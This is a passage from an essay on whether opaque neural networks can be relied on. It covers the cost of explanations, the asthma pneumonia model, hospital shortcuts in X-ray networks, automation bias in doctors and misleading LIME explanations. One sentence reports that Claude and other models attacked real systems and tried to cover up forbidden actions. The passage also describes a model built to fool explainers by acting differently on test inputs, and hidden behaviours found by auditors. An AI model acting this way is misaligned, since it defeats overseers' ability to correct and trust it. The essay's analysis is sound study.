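Even a person who had labelled every neuron in a network could struggle to answer some simple questions about it, because the answers take a great deal of computation. For example, a refused borrower might ask for the smallest number of facts about her that would have to change for the bank to accept her. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard this question is to answer for different kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs.

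The answer is easy to find for a weighted sum such as the loan score. An applicant with a missed payment, a new job and high debt scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 3 or more. She can start with the change that removes the most points, then make the next largest, until her score is below 3. Removing the missed payment brings her to 2, so one change is enough.

A decision tree, which is a series of questions that branches on each answer, is also manageable. The solution is the smallest number of answers that differ from the applicant's own on any path ending in acceptance.

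Neither shortcut works for a neural network, because the effect of one change can depend on all the others. For example, more time in her job might help the applicant only if her debts were also lower. Barceló and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete for neural networks. This means that a proposed set of changes is quick to check, but a fast method that always finds the smallest set would also give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, and whether one exists is the open question known as P versus NP.

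Trying every combination, the obvious method, soon becomes impractical. With 1,000 inputs, there are about 8 trillion ways to change exactly five of them. Smarter searches do much better in many cases, and the proof concerns only the worst case, so a bank may well be able to answer most of its customers. Still, finding the exact explanation may require a long search, even though the network produces the decision in a single run.

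People may also ask for the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision, whatever the other facts are. In the loan score, a missed payment and high debt together guarantee a refusal. Barceló and colleagues found that this problem is easy for weighted sums but NP-complete for decision trees, even though people find decision trees readable. It is probably harder still for neural networks.

### Who pays for an explanation

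A bank can estimate the value of accuracy. Suppose it lends $10,000 to each of 100,000 people, and a better model lowers the default rate from 3% to 2.9%. That is 100 fewer defaults, which saves $1 million if each default loses the whole loan. The value of an explanation is much harder to estimate, because it depends on faults that nobody has found yet. The bank will probably buy the more accurate model, and developers who compete for its business will invest in accuracy.

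Developers' spending is some evidence of this. Amodei, whose company has one of the largest interpretability teams, urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025 to put more resources into the field. FICO's choice of a readable kind of credit model suggests that buyers pay for explanations when they need them, but most buyers do not have to justify each output to a customer or a court.

Companies also want to solve safety problems soon, and this has drawn researchers away from seeking full explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on particular problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of networks completely, and it now gives more weight to research likely to affect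 safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needs to find out why. The change is therefore weak evidence that a full explanation is impossible. But a full explanation will probably take longer with fewer people working on it.

The models that researchers study keep changing. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, published its study of the model's features in May, and released the model's successor in June. A team that wants to explain a model in current use may have only months before customers move to the next one.

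Some of the work survives when this happens. Methods carry over, and Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, reuses the functions its neurons already had. Their labels also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. But a model trained from scratch has new neurons, so somebody has to do the labelling again.

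The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that the inner workings of general-purpose models remain poorly understood, that new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and that tests before release do not reliably show how a model will behave in use. It also notes that competition can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk. The report came out in February 2026, eight months before the dispute over neurons. The new work improves the outlook for interpretability, but nobody has yet used it to explain a leading model as a whole, so the report's assessment still holds.

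### Whether AI could do the explaining

Much of this work is repetitive, and AI agents already do some of it. They wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and Cammarata expects them to run experiments on neurons and circuits on a very large scale. The Breakout experiment showed that a language model can sometimes turn the weights of a small network into ordinary code. If agents can label a neuron for a few cents, the number of neurons behind a token, 286,000, is no longer a serious obstacle to labelling them.

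One worry is that people would rely on one opaque system to explain another. The tests in Tigges and colleagues' study partly address this. A description that predicts when a neuron will be active is useful whoever wrote it, and people can check the prediction without trusting the writer. Checking works less well for a claim such as "this model does not deceive its users", because nobody knows how to list all the predictions that follow from it.

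People would also need an explanation short enough to read. Given a database of a million correct descriptions, someone would still have to work out why the model refuses loans to people who have recently moved. Agents could summarise the database, but a summary leaves things out, and an error in it may be hard to spot. For many purposes, it would be enough if a person could ask the agents a specific question and check the answer by experiment.

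The greater difficulty is that AI also speeds up building. If a company trains a new model every six months and takes three years to explain one, it will have trained six more by the time it understands the first. If AI makes both ten times faster, the company trains a new model every 18 days and explains one in about 110 days, so it is still six models behind. Automation reduces that number only if it speeds up explanation more than building.

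The delay would still be shorter, which matters because people do not change their habits ten times faster. A company that learns of a fault after 110 days can warn its customers before they dismiss the staff who used to do the work, but after three years it may be too late. Automated interpretability could therefore reduce the harm even if it never caught up with the newest model. No one has shown that it can explain a large model in either period.

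### Whether adoption waits

Premise 2 is that people adopt systems without waiting for an explanation of how they work. Customers buy large language models from Anthropic, even though its undated information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* states that "nobody understands how large language models work".

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and that 16% used it every day. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to US Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

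These figures show that many people use AI, but they are weaker evidence that people depend on it. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email a few times a year could easily stop. The 16% who use AI every day are closer to what Weizenbaum had in mind, though even they may check its output. The surveys also leave out people who are subject to an opaque model without using one, such as the bank's loan applicants.

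Three quarters of American businesses do not use AI, and the figures do not record why. Some may be waiting until they can understand it, but cost, habit or a lack of obvious uses could also explain the number. Computing firms know better than most how little anyone understands the models, yet a high share of them use AI, which suggests that usefulness matters a great deal.

The most serious objection to premise 2 is that opacity keeps models out of some regulated work. American law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons, so a bank that cannot produce them takes a legal risk. In such cases, as Amodei noted, organizations do wait to understand a model before adopting it.

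But a law can require reasons for a decision without requiring anyone to understand the model that made it. A lender can keep its neural network and add post hoc explanations, which may satisfy the rule even if they are incomplete or inaccurate. The law then changes how the lender uses an opaque model but may not stop it from using one.

Strict regulation does not always require an explanation either. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of authorised medical devices that use AI had more than 1,200 entries, most of them in radiology. Many of these devices use neural networks to read scans. A manufacturer must provide evidence that a device is safe and effective to have it authorised, but can do so without explaining how the network recognises a tumour.

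## When it is reasonable to rely on a system nobody understands

Premise 3 is that testing a model's outputs cannot fully replace understanding it. Several philosophers and computer scientists think good tests are enough, and they can cite a long history of people safely using things they did not understand.

### Reliance, trust and dependence

Relying on a system means acting on its outputs. Suppose two hospitals use the same program to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and neither knows how it works. The first compares the program's answers with the final diagnoses of several hundred of its own patients, and repeats the comparison every month. The second starts using the program after reading only the brochure. Only the second hospital is relying on the program blindly, because it has no independent way to tell when the program is wrong.

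People can also rely blindly on a system whose workings they can follow. A loan officer can apply a simple points table for years and understand every step of the calculation, but without checking whether borrowers repay, the officer won't know whether the table works.

Trust is the expectation that a system will do well. A radiologist may distrust a program and still act on its answers because the hospital tells her to. Dependence is how hard it would be to stop using a system. The Royal Bank of Scotland's customers depended on its transaction software in 2012 whether or not they trusted it. Dependence makes blind reliance more dangerous, because an organisation that notices a fault may be unable to switch the system off.

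Relying on a system is justified when there is good evidence of how often it errs in the cases at hand and that error rate is acceptable for the decision. Neither condition is about how the system works. The dispute over premise 3 is about whether tests alone can provide that evidence.

### The case for testing

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. Aspirin is the usual example. Psychiatrists have also prescribed lithium for half a century to steady patients' moods, and why it works is still uncertain.

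London also argued that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene, taken with a form of vitamin A, would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than those not taking them. London concluded that where people know little about causes, they should choose the more accurate model even if they cannot understand it, because a less accurate one will miss more disease.

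Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posed a similar choice on Twitter in 2020. In his example, a cancer patient must choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. For every 100 patients who chose the human, ten more would go uncured, which is a large loss to accept for an explanation.

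Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this intuition into a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if it came from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results survive changes to the model, the record of earlier successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that most people who use machine learning already think this way without a name for it.

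Durán and Jongsma also doubt that making a model transparent would help as much as people expect. The usual method is to generate a post hoc explanation of the model's output, but the doctor then needs a reason to trust the program that produced the explanation, which may also be opaque. They still count transparency as one useful sign of reliability among others.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a black box problem at all. People usually want an interpretable model for some further purpose, such as making sure that it does not discriminate, and there may be other ways to achieve that. For example, a bank can compare its refusals across groups of applicants without examining the model's weights. Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from a justification for it. Pedeferri's summary of the paper (2021) quotes her comparison with someone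 who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. That description could be true without giving any reason to accept the answer.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll called the belief that some systems cannot be understood, and so cannot be governed, "the fallacy of inscrutability". He argued in 2018 that people can always examine a system's purpose, inputs and results, and that whoever deploys it should have to show that it is fit for its use. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, used Kroll's phrase in reply to Amodei's essay on interpretability. He told VentureBeat in 2025 that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and that some of the best safeguards, such as filtering a model's answers, work without looking inside it. Filtering can catch answers that are recognisably bad, such as instructions for making a bomb, but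 it will have more trouble with a risk score of 0.2 that should have been 0.6.

Some of these writers add that critics hold machines to a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people should not demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a human decision-maker, and that nobody can properly inspect human decisions either. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton gives the example of a handwritten digit, which people recognise at once without being able to say how, and the same is true of neural networks.

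It can be reasonable to use a network without a full account of its workings, just as patients trust a surgeon because of her exams, her years of supervised practice and her record, all of which are kinds of test. But tests are a better guide to how a human will perform. People have long experience of how human skill carries over and where it fails, so they can predict that a surgeon who does well in one hospital will probably do well in the next. They have much less experience of how neural networks fail. A program's blind spot can also affect more people than a surgeon's, which affects only her own patients, because every copy of the program shares it.

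Even Durán (2025) does not think that a high score is enough. *Beyond transparency* discusses a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using some 1,850 identity photographs. Its AUC was 0.954. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen criminal than to a randomly chosen non-criminal, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with the labels shuffled at random, it did no better than chance, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

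Durán objects that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their face, however well the network sorts photographs. Two sets of photographs may differ because of how somebody collected them. Seeing that the result is worthless requires some knowledge of crime and faces, but not an understanding of the network. This form of reliabilism therefore requires much more than good performance on a benchmark.

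### The model that learned that asthma protects people

In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers wanted to know whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The model would estimate each patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models the group could train. On one set of patients, they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that credit-scoring companies use.

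The group was also testing a less accurate method that produced readable rules. People noticed that one of these rules predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for other patients.

The doctors on the project thought that pneumonia patients with asthma probably did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals regard asthma as a serious danger in someone with pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of the others. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice trouble with their breathing sooner and get help faster. A hospital relying on a model that took asthma for a sign of low risk might send these patients home, without the treatment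 that was keeping them alive.

Nobody could read the neural network to check whether it had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers were sure it had, since it had trained on the same patients. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They decided against using the network because it might have learned similar patterns that no one had spotted. For example, if pregnant women also got prompt treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers instead chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could find the weight on asthma and change it.

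Their caution turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the original project. It associated both asthma and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death. Caruana's later account also lists heart disease. He believes the old network had picked up these patterns too, and that nobody knew because the readable rules had not included them.

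More testing on the same records would not have exposed the fault. The test patients had received the same quick care as the training patients, so a model that correctly rated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse.

London drew a different lesson from the story. The network correctly predicted who would die under normal care. The mistake would have been to use it to predict who would die if the hospital sent them home. On this view, the remedy is to test a model for the exact decision it will inform. Caruana agrees that a model can be right for one use and wrong for another. For example, an insurer setting money aside for future care would want to know that asthma patients with pneumonia tend to survive.

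But testing this network on admission decisions would have meant following its advice with real patients. Suppose a trial treated 1,000 patients as the network advised, 50 of them had asthma, and going home raised those 50 patients' risk of death from 5% to 15%. About five more of them would die. If the network's advice also saved eight of the other 950, there would be three fewer deaths overall, and nobody would notice the fault unless they looked at the asthma patients separately. Because the rule was readable, researchers found the fault before any patients were put at risk.

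This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, although it has limits. The hospitals never used the network, so it harmed no one, and its asthma rule is inferred from what the other models learned. The doctors' knowledge also mattered as much as the readable rule did, because someone without that knowledge might have read the rule and believed it.

### The networks that could tell hospitals apart

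Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The higher figure overstated the network's performance even at the hospitals it was trained on. Tested on each separately, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

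Anyone who guessed "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai image would look quite skilled without examining the lungs, because 34.2% of those images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. The researchers calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

They then trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it got more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images right. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture to show left and right. But most parts of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital, perhaps because the hospitals took and compressed their pictures differently. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards every time. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers realised only when they looked at the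 images again.

A network can recognise which hospital an image came from, but this does not prove that the pneumonia networks used that information. To test whether they did, the researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each, the network scored almost the same on new images from those hospitals (0.739) as on images from Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score on new images from the same hospitals, which is the usual test, rose to 0.899, while its score in Indiana fell to 0.641.

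The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia. The networks also did clearly worse at unfamiliar hospitals in only three of the team's five comparisons. But later work found the same weakness. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee report in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that their models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

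Zech and colleagues found the fault by testing the network, without working out what it was computing. Their study is therefore evidence against one kind of test, in which developers score the model on a held-out part of their own data. A supporter of testing can reasonably say that a trial at an outside hospital solved the problem.

Collecting records from more hospitals would not solve every problem of this kind. The same paper gives the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by putting a tube in the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube, and a network might learn to look for the tube. It could then do well in any hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way but fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. As with asthma, the misleading pattern comes from normal medical practice, so records from other hospitals would contain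 it too.

### What a drug trial controls

The comparison between AI systems and medicines holds only to the extent that their tests are similar. A drug trial usually assigns patients at random to the drug or an alternative, and a benchmark has no equivalent. Without random assignment, cure rates like those of Hinton's two surgeons can mislead. Suppose the AI surgeon cured 86 of 90 patients with early cancer and four of ten with late cancer, for a total of 90 out of 100. The human surgeon treated 50 of each and cured 49 of the early cases and 31 of the late ones, for a total of 80 out of 100. The human did better with both kinds of patient but has the lower overall cure rate because she took more of the hard cases. Random assignment would have made the two groups of patients similar and the comparison fair.

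Trials also measure what happens to patients, whereas a benchmark measures whether a model's output agrees with a label, which may be wrong. For the NIH images in the X-ray study, a program had produced the labels by searching radiologists' reports for signs of disease, so a perfect score on those images would have meant that the model always agreed with the program.

In a trial, doctors give the treatment, so its side effects can appear. A benchmark on old records cannot show what will happen once doctors start to follow the model. A drug also keeps the same compound after its trial, while a developer may retrain a model within weeks, and the old results then come from a version no longer in use.

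Opaque models can still be tested in trials. In 2018, researchers published a trial of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in primary care offices without a doctor interpreting the images. London asked for trials like this, limits on using a model for anything it had not been tested on, and regular checks after its release. His argument supports relying on opaque models that meet these conditions, but gives much less support to relying on models backed only by benchmark results.

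### How many tests a rare failure needs

Even a well-run trial can miss a rare failure. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it handles *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if a system handles *n* cases without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

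Showing that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. Someone also has to know the right answer each time. An expert who spent five minutes on each case would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000 of them.

A system that makes a million decisions a day and fails in 1 in 10,000 of them makes 100 mistakes a day. If people would get 1% of the same decisions wrong, they would make 10,000 mistakes, so the system may be a great improvement. A hundred mistakes a day hardly matter in spam filtering but could be disastrous in drug dosing. To show with the same confidence that the system makes no more than one mistake a day, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

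The trials must be independent, and often they are not. The NIH collection, for example, has 112,120 X-rays from only 30,805 patients, and a tester learns less from several X-rays of the same person than from X-rays of several different people.

The bound also applies only to patients on average. If 1% of the 30,000 test patients have asthma, there are only 300 of them, and finding no failures among them shows only that the failure rate for people with asthma is below 3/300, or 1%, which is a hundred times the bound for patients as a whole. A developer can test more people with asthma, but only if someone has thought to check that group. Understanding a model can help developers identify which groups to test.

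### When the cases change

These calculations are valid only if the system handles the same mix of cases in use as it did in testing. If the mix changes, which is called distribution shift, the bound no longer holds.

Suppose a program for reading X-rays makes a mistake on 1 in 100,000 images from familiar scanners and on 1 in 10 images from an unfamiliar scanner. If a share *s* of the images comes from the unfamiliar scanner, the overall error rate is 0.1 × *s* + 0.00001 × (1 − *s*). In testing, only 1 image in 10,000 comes from the unfamiliar scanner, so the error rate is about 2 in 100,000. The program then has a better than even chance of reading 30,000 test images without a mistake. If it does, its developer can announce a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

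A year later, hospitals have bought more of the new scanners, which now produce 5% of the images. The error rate is about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the announced limit. At a million images a day, that means about 5,000 mistakes daily. The program has not changed, and the developer did the statistics correctly.

More trials of the old kind would be a poor defence, because they would include very few images from the new scanner. A hospital can and should watch for changes in its images even without understanding the program, but it has to know which changes matter. Someone who knew that the program relied on the metal markers would worry if a hospital changed its markers, and could ignore a change in the colour of the walls. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote gives a model's ability to carry over to new settings as one of two reasons why opacity matters in medicine. The other is opacity's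 effect on how well doctors and machines make decisions together.

Using a system sometimes changes the cases it handles. The asthma patients in the old records survived because doctors treated them as high-risk. If hospitals had followed the neural network, they would have stopped that treatment, and the records would no longer have described what happened to such patients. Zittrain worried about attackers, who change the cases on purpose.

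Premise 3 therefore holds, though more for some systems than for others. Testing can replace understanding as long as conditions stay close to those of the test. Understanding is most useful when conditions may change or when testing would endanger people.

### When understanding is not needed

Relying on an opaque system is easiest to justify when the user can check its answer. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* compares such cases to using a spelling checker. A writer who overlooked a mistake can recognize it once the program marks it. Similarly, if an opaque program suggests a diagnosis that a doctor had not thought of, she can order a test to confirm it without needing to know how the program produced it. This works only if she does check and if checking is possible, and a predicted risk of death in the next month is much harder to confirm than a broken bone.

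Users who cannot check individual answers need evidence of how reliable the system is overall. That evidence should come from tests on the decision the system will inform, in the places where people will use it, with enough cases from each group that might be affected differently. Someone has to keep comparing the system's outputs with what happens afterwards, since the original test results may stop applying. The system should also do better than the realistic alternative, which in medicine may be a tired doctor or no doctor.

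How much evidence people need before relying on an opaque system depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Wood and Rebera give the example of an opaque system that picks out possible threats for security services. If it flags an unarmed man, an officer can check the video and see that he has no weapon. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, it may kill him before anyone looks. After reviewing the arguments on both sides in medicine, Blackman similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

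Some specialists would set a stricter standard. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 review of AI in neurosurgery, argues that people must understand how an AI system works before they can trust it with high-stakes decisions. Neurosurgeons have good reason to be strict, because they cannot undo a cut. But if Hinton's figures came from a fair trial in hospitals like the patient's own, this rule would lead to more deaths, with no clear benefit to patients.

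People who have good evidence that a system is reliable can still disagree about how to act on its output. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. When it predicts a raised risk, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe.

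A bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans is in a worse position than a hospital, because it only learns whether the people it lends to repay. It never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid, so even after years of tracking defaults, it is relying blindly on the network's refusals. It could check them by lending to a small random sample of the people the network would turn down and accepting the losses.

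## Whether people notice an opaque system's mistakes, and whether explanations help

Premise 4 is that people who use or oversee an opaque system do not reliably catch its errors. Researchers test this by putting known errors into a system's advice and counting how often people follow the wrong advice. They are looking for automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

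### Doctors using language models

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes each to diagnose six fictitious patients. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for each case. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

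*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If they did as well as the others on the three cases without planted errors, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading an error was probably even larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done with no advice.

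Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did make that comparison. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, then showed them the answers of a language model that looks up and cites medical sources, and let them revise their own. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65%).

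A case that misleads a program may also mislead a doctor, so a doctor who agrees with a program's wrong answer is not always deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when the suggestion was visible and 38.8% when it was hidden. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the suggestions were also more likely to include the right diagnosis among their top three (74.6% against 62.3%). Some of the study's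 authors work for the company that makes the assistant.

People sometimes accept recommendations they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study mostly of nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the right ones.

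Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

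The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, are much less capable than the best systems of late 2026. Better models make fewer errors, but doctors may catch a smaller share of them. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, and may become less vigilant when errors are rare.

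### What radiologists miss

The trials with language models build on earlier work in radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

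These drops are very large, but nobody read the same mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the mistakes might have happened anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions that the AI was simulated and had a high error rate, so the percentages do not carry over directly to hospitals.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms from 60 cases unaided, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial program marking suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the program missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the program. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases when using the program (0.44 instead of 0.47).

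The readers did not follow the program blindly. In 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, they correctly dismissed 39% with its help and 21% without it. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain part of the fall in detection. The researchers had also filled the set with difficult cases. A program that missed 14 of 40 cancers in ordinary screening would be of little use.

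Even so, the contrast between missed cancers and false alarms is plausible. A false alarm gives the reader a spot to examine, and she may decide it is harmless. When the program misses a cancer, it gives her no mark or explanation to question.

### Whether people and AI do better together

If people could tell when a program was wrong, they would accept its good advice and overrule the rest, and the two together would do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments to see whether this happens. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was more accurate. This fits the idea that people need to be good at a task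 to judge when advice about it is wrong.

People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

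In an October 2026 study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, there were 104 cases in which clinicians rejected an AI recommendation that differed from their own diagnosis. Their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. Telling clinicians to overrule the program more often would have made things worse. They lacked a way to tell which recommendations to reject, and explanations are supposed to give them one.

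### How a program explains a black box

A common way to produce a post hoc explanation is to test how a model's outputs change with its inputs, without examining its internal workings. LIME, a well-known version that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts from one case, such as a refused loan application, and generates many slightly different applications. It runs each through the model and records the output. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to those outputs, giving the most importance to the applications closest to the original. The weights in the formula are the explanation.

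Suppose a bank's network has learned a rule that nobody at the bank knows. It adds 0.01 to an applicant's risk score for each percentage point of her debt-to-income ratio, and adds 0.5 if she has lived at her address for less than 12 months. The bank refuses applicants who score 0.6 or more. An applicant who moved six months ago and whose debts equal 30% of her income scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the bank refuses her.

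The explaining program tries four similar applicants:

| Months at address | Debt (% of income) | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 35 | 0.85 |

The score rises with debt and does not change with time at the address. The formula 0.5 + 0.01 × debt fits all four cases perfectly, so the program reports that debt was the only factor. The applicant cuts her debts to 20% and applies again the next month. She scores 0.7, and the bank refuses her again. The bank would have accepted her if she had brought her debts below 10%, or if she had simply waited six months, which would have lowered her score to 0.3.

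Every number in that explanation was correct for applicants close to her. It misled her because the program never tried an applicant who had lived at an address for a year. If it had tried 3 and 21 months instead of 3 and 9, the fitted formula would have lowered the score by about 0.028 for each extra month. The explanation would then have shown that her recent move mattered, but it would have predicted that she could get the loan after a little more than ten months at her address, when the real rule requires twelve. The same refusal can therefore get two quite different explanations, depending on the range of values the program tries.

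Real models have many more inputs, and the cases that explanation programs invent may be unlike any real person. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built a model that discriminated by race when it judged real people but used a harmless factor when it judged invented cases. The explanations then pointed to the harmless factor.

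Other methods produce a heat map by covering parts of an image or calculating how much each pixel affects the output. A heat map shows which parts of the image affect the model's output, but a radiologist still has to guess what the model found there. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to treat a heat map as a prompt to look again, because the map can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

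Sanchez and Yu (2026) argue in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that an explanation method should pass tests before anyone relies on it. The method should reflect how the model actually produces its outputs and give similar explanations for similar inputs. They also want experts to review explanations without knowing which are genuine and which are decoys. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

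### Whether explanations help people catch errors

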